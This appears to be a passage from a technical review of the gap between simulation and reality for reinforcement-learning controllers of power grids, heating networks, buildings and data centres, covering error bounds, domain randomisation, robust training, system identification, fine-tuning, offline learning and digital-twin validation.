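Russell and colleagues give sensitivities of 1.55 to 1.61 for two neighbouring nodes. If the slope of each inverter is 0.5, the voltage error shrinks to 78% of its size at each one-second step with only the first inverter operating, and to 81% with only the second. With both operating, it grows by 57% per step. An engineer who trained a policy for one of these inverters while holding the other's output constant would see it work well in simulation, but the real feeder would be unstable.

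The simulation may also leave out a much slower controller, as the standard model of the 1996 blackout left out automatic generation control. Sometimes engineers cannot add the missing controller, because manufacturers often do not provide details of the local control logic inside their equipment, as Lademann and colleagues found.

A simulator can also leave out the whole electricity grid. Software for training building controllers usually scores cost, comfort and peak demand but does not calculate voltages. In *AutoB2G*, Zhang, Sethuvenkatraman and colleagues (2026) connected a building simulator to a grid simulator and trained policies with and without a grid term in the reward. With one training algorithm, the rate of voltage violations was 6.6% without the grid term and 2.1% with it. With another, the rates were 1.1% and 0.1%, though the 1.1% figure varied by about one percentage point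 between runs. All four policies caused fewer violations than the baseline (35.2%) or a rule-based controller (42.1%), but a score based on the buildings alone would not have shown the violations that remained when the policies were trained without the grid term.

### Rare events

An event that happens once in ten years and lasts half an hour takes up about one in 175,000 half-hour steps. A training run of 3 million steps, which Pan and colleagues allotted to one of their feeder tasks, would contain about 17 such events, and only if the simulator generated them at all. If the voltage drops to a level that never occurred in training, a neural network still produces an output, but training has not tested whether that output is sensible.

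Good average results can hide such failures. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained an agent to relieve overloaded lines by changing the grid's topology. Its "survivability" peaked at 98.43% in simulation, well above that of a standard algorithm. The average doesn't show whether the failures in the remaining 1.6% were random or all followed the loss of one particular line, a difference that would matter a great deal to an operator.

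*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a second policy trained to minimise the grid controller's reward. This policy found conditions in which controllers that had won a grid-operation competition performed badly. In one version it had access to the controller's parameters, and in the other it practised on a copy that the researchers had trained themselves. Because the policy searched for harmful conditions, the results overstate how often such failures would occur by chance, but they show that the controllers had weaknesses the competition had not revealed.

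### Policies that exploit the simulator

The errors described so far do not depend on what the policy does. Training can make their effects worse because it searches for whatever scores highest in the simulator, including behaviour that scores highly only because the simulator is wrong.

Even when a simulator's random errors average zero, choosing the policy with the highest score tends to select one whose simulated score is too high. If 100 candidate policies would all score exactly 20 on the real feeder, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best simulated score will average about 22.5, although the winning policy is no better than the others.

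Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. In simplified notation, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}(\theta)\right] \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{J}(\theta)\right]$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and Ĵ is its score on a random sample of simulators. The left side is the score that training reports, on average. The right side is the best score that any single policy can really expect. Even if the simulators are right on average, then, the reported score is too optimistic.

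A controller on a distribution feeder can exploit a simulator's errors without behaving strangely. If the reward favours using as much solar power as possible, the best policy in simulation lets the voltage rise to exactly the limit of 1.050 per unit. If the real line has slightly more resistance than the simulated one, the voltage will reach 1.053 and break the limit. An engineer would have left a margin for this, but the controller doesn't learn to, because a margin reduces solar output and brings no benefit in a simulation where the line always matches the model.

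Improving a simulator's average accuracy may not help much. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose judging a simulator by the policy for which it is most misleading:

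$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|$$

Here *M* is the real system and *M̂* is the simulator. In experiments on simple control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. It needs data from the real system in the conditions where the simulator is most misleading. On a power grid, operators may well work hard to avoid those conditions, so the data would be scarce.

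### How small errors add up

A classic result in reinforcement learning, the *simulation lemma*, limits how far all of this can go. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator's per-step error is at most ε in *total variation*. This means that no event at the next step differs in probability by more than ε between the simulator and the real system. Then for any policy π,

$$\left| V^{\pi}_{M} - V^{\pi}_{\hat{M}} \right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

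The denominator is squared because an error at one step affects all later steps, and every step can add a new error. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the classic formula counts some errors more than once. They derived a smaller bound, which for exact rewards is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

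and proved that nobody can improve on it.

| Per-step error ε | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |

The example that proves the bound exact can be applied to a power grid. The simulated grid never fails and scores 1 at each step. The real grid is the same, except that at every step it has probability ε of a permanent blackout, after which it scores 0. With ε = 0.01, the simulated value is 100 and the real value is 50.3. Leaving a 1% risk per step out of an otherwise accurate simulation therefore nearly doubles the estimated value.

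The lemma compares one policy on two systems. Lobel and Parr also show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best possible real policy by up to twice the bound. This shortfall can reach 18 points out of 100 for ε = 0.001 and 99.5 for ε = 0.01, which leaves almost no guarantee.

The lemma is hard to apply to a power-flow simulator because the simulator predicts one exact voltage. If the real voltage also has one exact value but differs from the prediction by 0.0001, the two outcomes do not overlap, so the total variation is 1, the largest possible. Dann and colleagues suggest other measures for continuous quantities, such as the Wasserstein distance, that are small when the predicted and real values are close.

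A bound on value is also a weak guarantee against rare violations. If each step scores 1 when all voltages are in the band and 0 otherwise, a violation in one step out of 10,000 lowers the value from 100 to 99.99. The bound of 9.0 for ε = 0.001 is 900 times this difference. The lemma could guarantee such a low violation rate only if the simulator's per-step error were about one in a million. An hour at 1.051 per unit also scores the same as an hour of blackout. A heavier penalty for blackouts would distinguish them, but it would also loosen the bound, which grows in proportion to the range of the rewards.

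### A favourable test by New England's grid operator

These bounds describe the worst case, and real modelling errors may do much less harm. Researchers from New Mexico State University and ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in six US states, studied this in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained voltage controllers on deliberately faulty grid models and tested them on accurate ones.

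Each episode began with a different pattern of load and generation. The controller then acted repeatedly, for example by changing the generators' voltage settings, until every voltage was between 0.95 and 1.05 or it ran out of attempts. The researchers used a 14-bus test grid and a synthetic 200-bus grid based on Illinois (a *bus* is a point where lines, loads or generators connect). There were four training conditions:

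- an exact model;
- an 8% impedance error on one line;
- a 20% impedance error on one line;
- random errors of up to 20% in either direction on all lines.

Each condition had 10,000 training and 5,000 test episodes and was repeated with five random seeds. The controllers were close to optimal in every condition, usually restoring all voltages with a single action. When the reward also included energy lost in the lines, a faulty model could increase those losses somewhat, but the controllers still kept the voltages within the band.

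In separate tests, the researchers changed the grid's topology. On the 200-bus grid, they randomly disconnected one of the ten most heavily loaded lines. They then reduced ISO New England's own model from about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. They trained a controller on 20 selected outages of one or two components and tested it on 10 new outages over 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltage violations in one action in every new test case.

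This is good evidence that impedance errors of the size found in ordinary records do not necessarily ruin steady-state voltage control. The gain example suggests why. If the simulated impedance is within 20% of the true one, *a* lies between about 0.83 and 1.25, so a voltage error of 0.08 falls to 0.02 or less after one correction, well inside the band. Errors that differ randomly from line to line also partly cancel over a long path.

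Shi and colleagues conclude that the controllers are suitable for managing real grids, which is more than their tests show. The "real" grid was another simulation that used the same equations as the training model and differed only in its impedances. No measurements were late or missing, and no loads behaved unexpectedly. The outage test on the New England model did not include impedance errors, so no experiment combined an inaccurate model with an outage that was new to the controller. Above all, a controller that caused growing oscillations on a real feeder could pass this kind of test, because in a power flow calculation the voltages always settle before the next action.

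### When the grid does not wait for the next action

*Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) studies faster control, using a 39-bus model of the New England grid with ten generators. The simulation updates the generators' rotor angles and speeds every 20 milliseconds over two seconds. Training included an extra term that penalised behaviour likely to lead to instability, and without it the learned controller could be unstable. This instability appeared in simulation, before any differences between the model and the real grid could add to it.

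Comparable tests of learned controllers on real grids are scarce, but Lademann and colleagues report one on a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network has a boiler, a controllable heat store and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. Engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the plant, and it included the local control logic. In a two-day check, the simulated totals were within 6% of the measured total for electricity and 5% for gas.

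| | Rule-based, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rule-based, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned controller beat the rule-based controller on all three measures in simulation but did worse on all three in the plant, although it ran stably. The exact differences are uncertain because the real trials lasted only three days and began from different storage temperatures. Those limitations are less likely to explain why the learned controller's temperature shortfall rose from 0.9 K in simulation to 3.5 K in the plant, since the rule-based controller's shortfall was 1.1 K in both. The two-day check had compared total energy, and a simulator can get totals right while getting the temperature at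 a particular moment wrong. Calibration had also given a warning sign, because several parameters ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed.

Simple models sometimes work much better than this. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reviews a study by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained a policy on a simplified model of a building that stores heat and cold in its own structure. In simulation, the policy matched an idealised optimising controller on temperature but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The building's temperature changes slowly, so a controller has many chances to correct a mistake before anyone feels it. But the Darmstadt network was also slow by grid standards, with a control action every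 three minutes, and its learned controller still did worse than the rules it replaced. There are few other cases to compare, since only 11% of the building-control studies in an earlier review by Wang and Hong had tested a controller in a real building.

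## Which training methods narrow the gap, and how well do they work?

Engineers can narrow the reality gap by training a policy that tolerates errors in the simulator, or by using data from the real system to correct the simulator or the policy. Most of these methods come from robotics, and researchers have mostly tested the versions for power grids on a second simulator that stands in for the real grid.

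### Training on many simulators

*Domain randomisation* replaces the single simulator with a family of simulators that differ in their parameters. Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Build a simulator and calibrate it.
2. Choose the uncertain parameters, such as line impedances or loads, and give each one a range.
3. At the start of each training episode, draw a value for every parameter and keep it until the episode ends.
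4. Update the policy from the rewards, then draw again.
5. Run the finished policy on the real system without further training.

The aim is the best average value over the family:

$$\pi_{DR} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\nu}\left[V^{\pi}_{M}\right]$$

Here ν is the distribution from which training draws each simulator M. Robotics researchers have used the method to fly a quadrotor with a policy trained only on synthetic images, and to turn objects in a robot hand after varying the simulated friction. Muratore and colleagues moved policies straight from randomised simulators to two laboratory rigs, one that balances a ball and one that balances a pole on a cart. They compared each candidate policy with the best one that training could find on a sample of simulators, and stopped training once the difference was small. This guards against the overoptimistic scores that come from optimising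 on a limited sample.

Very wide ranges can make training unstable, as Da and colleagues point out. Some robotics groups therefore start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves.

### The average, the worst case and the price of caution

Consider again the inverter on a feeder with two parallel supply lines, where the sensitivity *a* is 1 with both lines connected and 2 with one line out. If the controller applies a fraction *g* of the full correction, the voltage error follows

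$$x(k+1) = (1 - g\,a)\,x(k)$$

A controller trained only on the intact feeder uses *g* = 1, and its error never dies away once a line trips. If randomised training includes the outage in 1% of episodes and minimises the average squared error after one correction, the best value of *g* is 0.98. This leaves 2% of the error on the intact feeder and 96% on the damaged one. The outage is too rare to affect the average much, so it hardly changes the policy.

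*Robust training*, also called adversarial training, replaces the average with the worst case. Hu and colleagues write the aim in terms of costs as

$$\pi_{RT} = \arg\min_\pi \max_{\Theta\in\mathcal{E}} \left[V^{\pi}(\Theta) - V^{*}(\Theta)\right]$$

where Θ is one simulator in the family 𝓔. They subtract the best achievable cost V\* because a few simulators in which every controller does badly would otherwise dominate the maximum. On the two-line feeder, the worst-case choice is *g* = 0.67. It leaves a third of the error whether or not a line is out, and the result doesn't depend on how often outages happen.

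Designing for the worst case makes the controller respond more slowly under normal conditions. The table shows the worst-case choice for a controller that must handle every sensitivity from 1 up to a stated maximum, and how that controller performs on the intact feeder.

| Highest sensitivity in training | Fraction *g* applied | Error left after one step | Steps until less than a tenth is left |
|---|---|---|---|
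| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 60% | 5 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 80% | 11 |

A few extra steps may not matter for ordinary voltage control, but they could in an emergency that develops within seconds. Training a policy on a wide range of line resistances also makes it more cautious, so it keeps a larger voltage margin and uses less solar power.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* tests randomisation by training policies in a model house and moving them to one with a different heat pump, solar capacity and insulation. The paper calls the second house real but describes it with the same kind of parameters as the first, which suggests that it is also simulated. The policies eventually beat a rule-based controller on cost and comfort. The best trade-off between the two came from a variant that returns more often to the training scenarios from which the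 policy still has most to learn. However, every learned policy raised costs markedly during its first winter.

### Policies that infer which system they are in

The inverter needs a cautious gain only until the controller can detect whether a line is out. Suppose the error is 0.04 and the controller applies *g* = 0.67. The error falls by 0.027 on the intact feeder and by 0.053 on the damaged one. A controller that stores its last action and the last voltage can therefore distinguish the two cases after one step, then use the right gain to remove the rest of the error.

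Policies trained by domain randomisation often use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next and can use it to infer how the current simulator behaves. The policy learns to do this without being programmed to, because adjusting to the current simulator gives a better average score than treating all simulators alike.

The inference needs a disturbance large enough to measure. If the initial error is only 0.002, the two feeders differ by about 0.0013 after the first correction, and ordinary meter noise could hide that. Such a policy can infer little from a grid in quiet operation until something goes wrong, unless the controller deliberately disturbs the voltage.

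### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved that randomisation can work without any data from the real system. For a family of *M* simulators and a run of *H* steps, the policy with the best average satisfies

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where *D* limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, running four times as long only doubles the bound, so the guaranteed loss per step is halved. This depends on memory. A policy without it may lose the same amount at every step indefinitely.

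Suppose some policy loses at most *C* points on each of the *M* simulators in the family. The randomised policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most *C* and its total loss is at most *M* × *C*. In the worst case, all of that loss falls on the one simulator that matches the real system. With *C* = 2 and *M* = 20, the randomised policy is guaranteed only to lose no more than 40 points on the real system, while worst-case training would guarantee a loss of no more than 2.

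These results rest on conditions that a power grid may not meet:

- **The real system must be in the family.** This is the central assumption, and both Chen's group and Hu's make it. Neither bound covers a real system that lies outside the family.
- **Training must often draw simulators close to the real one.** With continuous ranges, the bound is divided by the probability of doing so. If ten line impedances each vary by ±20%, and "close" means within 2% on all ten, the probability is about one in ten billion. Hu and colleagues criticise the earlier result on this ground.
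- **Mistakes must be reversible.** Suppose one action is harmless in the first simulator but causes a permanent blackout in the second, and the only alternative does the reverse. If nothing reveals beforehand which simulator is the true one, every policy risks total failure. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can then grow in proportion to *H*, which is as bad as it can get. Operators can restore a grid after a blackout, but that takes hours, while the controller acts every few seconds.

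Hu and colleagues' own bound, for worst-case training, also grows with the square root of *H*. It holds for linear systems that settle without control. The western American grid in the last minute before the 1996 break-up did not meet that condition, because its oscillations were growing.

### A mechanism missing from every simulator

Varying parameters cannot add a mechanism that none of the simulators contains. Take the worst-case controller with *g* = 0.67, which removes two-thirds of the error per step in both of its simulated feeders. Now give the real feeder a one-step delay that no simulator included:

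$$x(k+1) = x(k) - g\,a\,x(k-1)$$

The error still dies away with both lines connected, but with one line out, *g* × *a* is 1.33 and the error grows by about 15% per step. The controller is robust to the outage in simulation but makes the voltage unstable when the outage happens on the real feeder.

Memory may make this worse. Until a delayed correction takes effect, the voltage looks the same as it would on a feeder that barely responds, and training favours larger corrections for such feeders. Engineers can add the delay to the simulators and randomise its length, but they can do this only for mechanisms they have thought of.

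### Adapting an emergency controller to the next hour

The most detailed grid study of adaptation is *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (2021), by Huang, Chen and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Google. They trained a controller for emergencies in which air-conditioner motors stall after a short circuit and hold the voltage down for several seconds. The controller has to disconnect enough customers for the voltage to recover, but as few as possible.

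Its policy receives an additional input *c*, a short list of numbers that changes how it behaves. Training alternates between finding the best *c* for each simulated grid condition, with the network's weights fixed, and improving the weights, with those values of *c* fixed. Five minutes to an hour before operation, the operator builds a simulation of the forecast grid condition and repeats only the search for *c*, which is much quicker than retraining the network.

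Huang and colleagues tested the method on a standard 300-bus grid model in which the controller could cut load at 46 buses. They trained the controller on four patterns of generation and load and one set of air-conditioner parameters. They then tested it on 1,224 scenarios that combined nine new patterns, four new sets of motor parameters and 34 new faults.

| | Adaptive policy | Single policy | Optimisation with a model |
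|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 11.6 hours | 9.5 hours | none |
| Adaptation to one grid condition | 5.3 minutes | none | none |
| Computing the actions for one 8-second emergency | 0.72 seconds | 0.72 seconds | 63.31 seconds |

The adaptive policy scored better than the single policy in 95.51% of the scenarios. In 70 scenarios, it restored the voltage to the required level and the single policy did not. This is good evidence that one policy trained over many conditions can fail when conditions change a lot, and that a small adjustment can prevent many of those failures. The model-based optimisation gave similar results to the adaptive policy in Huang and colleagues' example, but took longer to compute than the emergency lasted.

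The target in every case was another setting of the same simulator, and the method adapted to it in simulation. The method can therefore handle a grid that has changed since training, provided the operator has an accurate model of the new condition. If the model of the next hour contains incorrect motor data, the search will optimize *c* for that incorrect data. The search also could not run on a live grid, because it tests each candidate by simulating faults.

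### Fitting the simulator to measurements

*System identification* uses data from the real system to estimate the simulator's parameters η. In its simplest form, it looks for the values that best predict each recorded next state *s* from the state and action before it:

$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_\eta \sum_k \left\lVert s_{k+1} - f_\eta(s_k, a_k)\right\rVert^2$$

An engineer then checks the fitted model against data not used to fit it, and trains the policy on the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes this procedure for a testbed cooled with outside air. The researchers recorded the testbed's behaviour, fitted neural networks to it, and added a thermodynamic model of the cooling coils. They trained the policy entirely on these models before it took control of the testbed. They ruled out learning directly on the equipment because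 a bad trial could overheat the servers and shut them down.

An ordinary fit gives one value per parameter and does not show how uncertain that value is. *Bayesian calibration* gives a distribution instead. It starts with a prior belief about the parameters and weights it by how well each value explains the data:

$$p(\eta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \eta)\, p(\eta)$$

Suppose a utility's records give a line's reactance as 0.040 per unit, with a standard deviation of 0.010 because the records are old. Measurements suggest 0.055, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both errors follow a normal distribution, the combined estimate is 0.052, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045. Training can now draw reactances from roughly 0.043 to 0.061 instead of 0.020 to 0.060. The controller can be less cautious because the range is narrower, and the measured value is no longer near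 the edge of the range.

Fickinger and colleagues study a method they call offline domain randomisation, which combines calibration and randomisation by fitting the sampling distribution to recorded data before training starts. They argue that ordinary uniform randomisation has weak guarantees partly because it ignores such data. One of its bounds grows with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so doubling that number makes the bound about eight times worse.

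Both kinds of fit assume that the model has the right structure. If the model lacks a mechanism, the parameters may shift to compensate, and the distribution can narrow around wrong values. This may have happened at the Darmstadt heating network, where several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges. Both kinds of fit also need recordings with enough variation to show each parameter's effect.

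### Voltage control on an unknown grid

A controller can create that variation itself. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and in Grenoble developed a way for a load to help control the voltage without any model of the network (Araúz, Labonne and colleagues, *A Measurement-Driven Digital-Twin Methodology for Flexible Loads Voltage Control in Unknown Grids*, 2026). Their example is a building's heating and cooling system, which can vary its power consumption *P* for a short time without making the rooms uncomfortable.

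The load first raises and lowers its own consumption in a regular pattern and records the voltage *V* at its connection. A regression then finds the coefficients of

$$|V| \approx C_1 + C_2 P + C_3 P^2$$

and the controller chooses the power at which this formula predicts the desired voltage. When the fit becomes poor or the grid changes, it repeats the probing. This is system identification with a simple control rule and involves no reinforcement learning. The same local model could tell a learned policy how sensitive its part of the grid is.

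The formula treats everyone else's consumption as noise, so it works best when probing is much faster than changes in other loads. Across 10,000 simulated combinations of the other load's size and speed, it explained more than 90% of the voltage variation in just over 30% of cases, and more than 80% in about 80% of cases.

Araúz and colleagues then ran the grid on one real-time simulator and the load on another, connected by analogue signals. The typical voltage deviation was 4.07 volts under a conventional rule, which changes power in fixed proportion to the voltage error, and 1.01 volts under the best of their own control rules. With disturbances five times as large, the deviations were 4.06 and 1.26 volts. The test included noise and communication delays that an ordinary simulation would leave out, but both the grid and the load were still simulated. The researchers have not yet tested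 faults or changes in topology.

In the examples shown, probing changed the voltage by between 1.3% and just under 4%, which is a noticeable part of the permitted range. Several loads on one street would also have to probe at different times, because otherwise each load's estimate of how its own consumption affects the voltage would include the effects of the others.

### Learning a correction to the physics

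Engineers sometimes know most of the physics but not all of it. They can keep the physics model *f* and train a second model *h* to predict its errors:

$$s_{k+1} = f_\eta(s_k, a_k) + h_\phi(s_k, a_k)$$

The steps are to run the physics model on recorded states and actions, subtract its predictions from the measured results, fit *h* to the differences, and train the policy on the sum. A correction of this kind, often called a residual model, can supply a missing mechanism as long as it receives the right inputs. In the feeder with a one-step delay, the physics model predicts the effect of the current action when the real voltage is still responding to the previous one. The error is

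$$a\,\left[u(k) - u(k-1)\right]$$

where *u* is the correction that the controller applies. If *h* also receives the previous action, it can learn this exactly. If it receives only the current voltage and action, it cannot, however much data the engineers collect. A residual model can also be badly wrong in conditions that the recordings don't contain, and a policy may then learn to exploit its errors.

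*Reinforcement Twinning* (Schena, Marques and colleagues, 2023) continually fits a physics-based model to incoming data while training a controller. The fitting adjusts the model's *closure laws*, formulas for behaviour that the basic equations leave open. The method trains two policies in parallel, one by optimising on the model and the other by reinforcement learning. The better policy controls the real system, and a copy of it replaces the other policy if that one stops improving. In tests on simulations of a wind turbine, a flapping-wing drone and a tank for very cold liquids, the models needed only a few iterations to fit. The simulations that stood in for the real systems were simplified and had a known closure law, so these tests were easier than one on a working turbine, for which nobody has the exact formula.

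### Steering training away from unrealistic situations

*Domain adaptation* brings the policy's experience closer to the real system without changing the simulator. In robotics, it often means processing camera images so that simulated and real ones look alike to the policy. *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) presents a version for electricity networks, developed at the German research institute fortiss.

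These training methods address the battery losses and sensor errors that simulators often ignore. In a simulator without losses, charging a battery is profitable whenever the price will be higher later. If the real battery returns only 65% of the energy, the later price has to be at least 1.54 times as high (1/0.65) to break even, so a policy trained without losses would make many trades that lose money.

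Their method has two parts. A classifier learns during training to distinguish situations that are likely on the real system from those that occur only in the simulator, and it changes the reward to discourage the unrealistic ones. A simple way to do this is to add

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

to the reward, where *q* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the real system. A transition equally common in both adds nothing, while one with *q* = 0.01 costs 4.6 points. The second part is a recurrent network that removes noise and systematic errors from the sensor readings before the policy uses them. Its training data come from normal scheduled operation, so nobody has to experiment on the live network.

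The researchers tested the method on a small network with a solar plant, a load and a battery, using ten random seeds for each of three battery efficiencies:

| Real battery efficiency | Largest reported cost saving |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6% |
| 65% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 10.2% |

Voltages stayed within their limits. The researchers set the efficiency of the "real" battery themselves, so this was evidently a second simulation. The small saving at 80% makes sense because a simulator that ignores losses is less wrong at that efficiency. At 50%, there are probably few profitable trades for any policy to find. The figures are upper values, so typical savings may be lower. Because of its design, the method can discourage a policy from relying on false simulator behaviour but can't teach it about useful real behaviour that the simulator never produces.

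### Continuing to learn on the real system

*Fine-tuning* lets a policy keep learning on the real equipment after training in simulation. It needs no accurate model, because every update uses data from the equipment itself. But the policy makes its mistakes on live equipment, and it learns slowly. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 43,200 decisions in a 150-day heating season, far fewer than the millions of steps common in simulation.

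In *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a policy in two real offices in Dübendorf, Switzerland, where it controlled a valve that sends warm water through the ceiling. They first trained the policy on a calibrated model of one office, then let it keep learning while it ran there. Next they transferred it to the second office, which had a different façade and temperature range, and combined fine-tuning with imitation of an expert controller.

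The researchers report energy savings of 6% to 40% and 30% to 50% better temperature control than two conventional controllers and a learned controller without prior training. The transferred policy ran in a real office, which makes this stronger evidence than a test on a second simulator. However, the researchers ran the competing controllers on digital models of the offices, so any error in those models affects the measured advantage. They also did not compare any two controllers in the same real winter.

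*Meta-learning* trains a policy on many tasks so that fine-tuning it on a new one takes only a few updates. In *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026), a battery controller trained this way made about 15 orderly charging cycles in its first 30 updates. A controller trained from scratch made roughly 50 irregular ones, which would wear out a real battery faster.

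A policy that adapts quickly can still break operating limits while it adapts. *Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption* (2024) used 100,000 records from a real grid, provided for a State Grid Corporation of China competition. When generators started or stopped suddenly, the policy's early decisions pushed the unit that balances supply and demand past its limits, though the policy found a workable solution within one round of interaction. The violation did no harm in simulation, but on the real grid it would have happened before the policy had learned to avoid it.

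Fine-tuning on the live system suits slow systems whose failures are mild, such as office temperature control, where a mistake might leave a room a little too warm. On a grid, where one wrong action can trip a relay, the policy would need narrow limits on the actions it may try. An operator could instead distil the trained policy into fixed rules and not let it learn on the live system.

Because networks differ, a voltage policy trained for one grid normally needs retraining from scratch for another, as Kumar and Ravikumar (2025) point out in *Transfer Learning Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-Var Control in Smart Grids*. They propose starting from the existing policy instead.

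### Learning from operating logs

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy using only operating records, and power stations and data centres often have years of them. These records contain few unusual actions, so the policy may come to prefer an unusual action that looks good only because there is little data on it.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two remedies. One lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely occur in the logs. The other keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, for example by maximising

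$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, \pi(s))\right] - \beta\, d(\pi, \pi_{\text{log}})$$

where *d* measures how far the new policy π departs from the logged one. A large β is safer but leaves little room for improvement, and with a very large β the policy simply copies the operators.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, tried to get further from the logged behaviour without trusting the data too much. Their system adjusts the combustion in coal-fired power stations, where a single unit has 70 to 100 important continuous controls. It works as follows:

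1. Fit a recurrent network to the logs as a simulator. Its parts follow the path of the process from the coal mills to the burner and the steam circuit.
2. Start from recorded states and use the simulator to predict what the current policy would cause.
3. Add small random changes to each input, and discard the prediction if the output varies too much.
4. Estimate how common each remaining situation is in the logs, and lower the reward for the rare ones.
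5. Train the policy on these predictions together with the real records.

The reward is weighted 80% towards combustion efficiency and 20% towards lower nitrogen oxide emissions. To enforce limits on load, pressure and temperature, the system separately estimates future violations and applies a penalty that keeps rising while this estimate exceeds a threshold. It also makes two estimates of future reward and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating. It doesn't do this for violations, because the lower estimate would understate the danger.

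The filter in step 3 catches unstable predictions, but predictions can be stable and still wrong. Step 4 helps because the model is more likely to be right where it has a lot of data. Training requires considerable data. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that it used one to two years of operating records.

Zhan and colleagues put the system into four large coal-fired plants in China and report better combustion efficiency in experiments there. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports energy savings of 14% to 21% from offline learning in a production data centre. Unlike the grid methods above, both were tested on real equipment at industrial scale. But offline learning is easier in a plant with years of detailed logs and fairly steady operation. Grid operators most need help in emergencies, which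 are rare in their logs.

The evidence for each method depends heavily on where researchers have been allowed to test it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that even in data-centre cooling, algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deploying them.

| Method | Main assumption | Data from the real system | Strongest infrastructure test |
|---|---|---|---|
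| Domain randomisation | The real system lies within the simulated family | None beyond plausible ranges | Home energy control, probably in a second simulator |
| Robust training | The same, and a slower response is acceptable | None beyond plausible ranges | Competition grid controllers, in simulation |
| Adaptation through an additional input | The model of the forecast condition is accurate | Current forecast | Huang and colleagues: 300-bus grid, second simulator |
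| System identification | The model has the right structure | Measurements with enough variation | Heating network in Darmstadt, real equipment; the learned controller did worse than the rules |
| Live probing | Other loads change slowly | The load's own voltage and power | Araúz and colleagues: two linked real-time simulators |
| Learned correction | Its inputs include whatever causes the error | Measurements to compare with predictions | Schena and colleagues: wind turbine and cold-liquid tank, both simulated |
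| Domain adaptation | The simulator can produce the useful real behaviour | Records of normal operation | Cubides-Herrera and colleagues: small network with a battery, evidently simulated |
| Fine-tuning | Early mistakes do little harm | Continuous data from live control | Coraci and colleagues: two real offices |
| Offline learning | The logs cover the conditions and actions that matter | One to two years of logs in the coal plants | Zhan and colleagues: four working coal-fired plants |

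## What can a digital twin show about a controller before it is deployed?

Researchers have tested most methods for narrowing the reality gap only on a second simulator. An operator with a digital twin of the actual feeder can run a better test by trying the new controller on the twin before connecting it to real equipment. That test is only as reliable as the twin, so engineers have to test the twin first.

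### Checking the twin itself

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) divides this work into three tasks:

- **Verification** checks that the program solves its equations correctly. For a power flow, an engineer can confirm that generation equals load plus losses.
- **Validation** compares the model with the real system, to judge whether it is accurate enough for its intended use.
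- **Uncertainty quantification** estimates how wrong a prediction could be and how much each source of error contributes.

A program that solves its equations perfectly, but with the wrong resistance for a line, passes verification and fails validation.

Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, stress that a model is valid only for a stated purpose, accuracy and range of conditions. If any of these changes, the model needs to be validated again. A utility that has validated a feeder model for estimating hourly energy losses still doesn't know whether the model can reproduce an inverter's response within 20 milliseconds.

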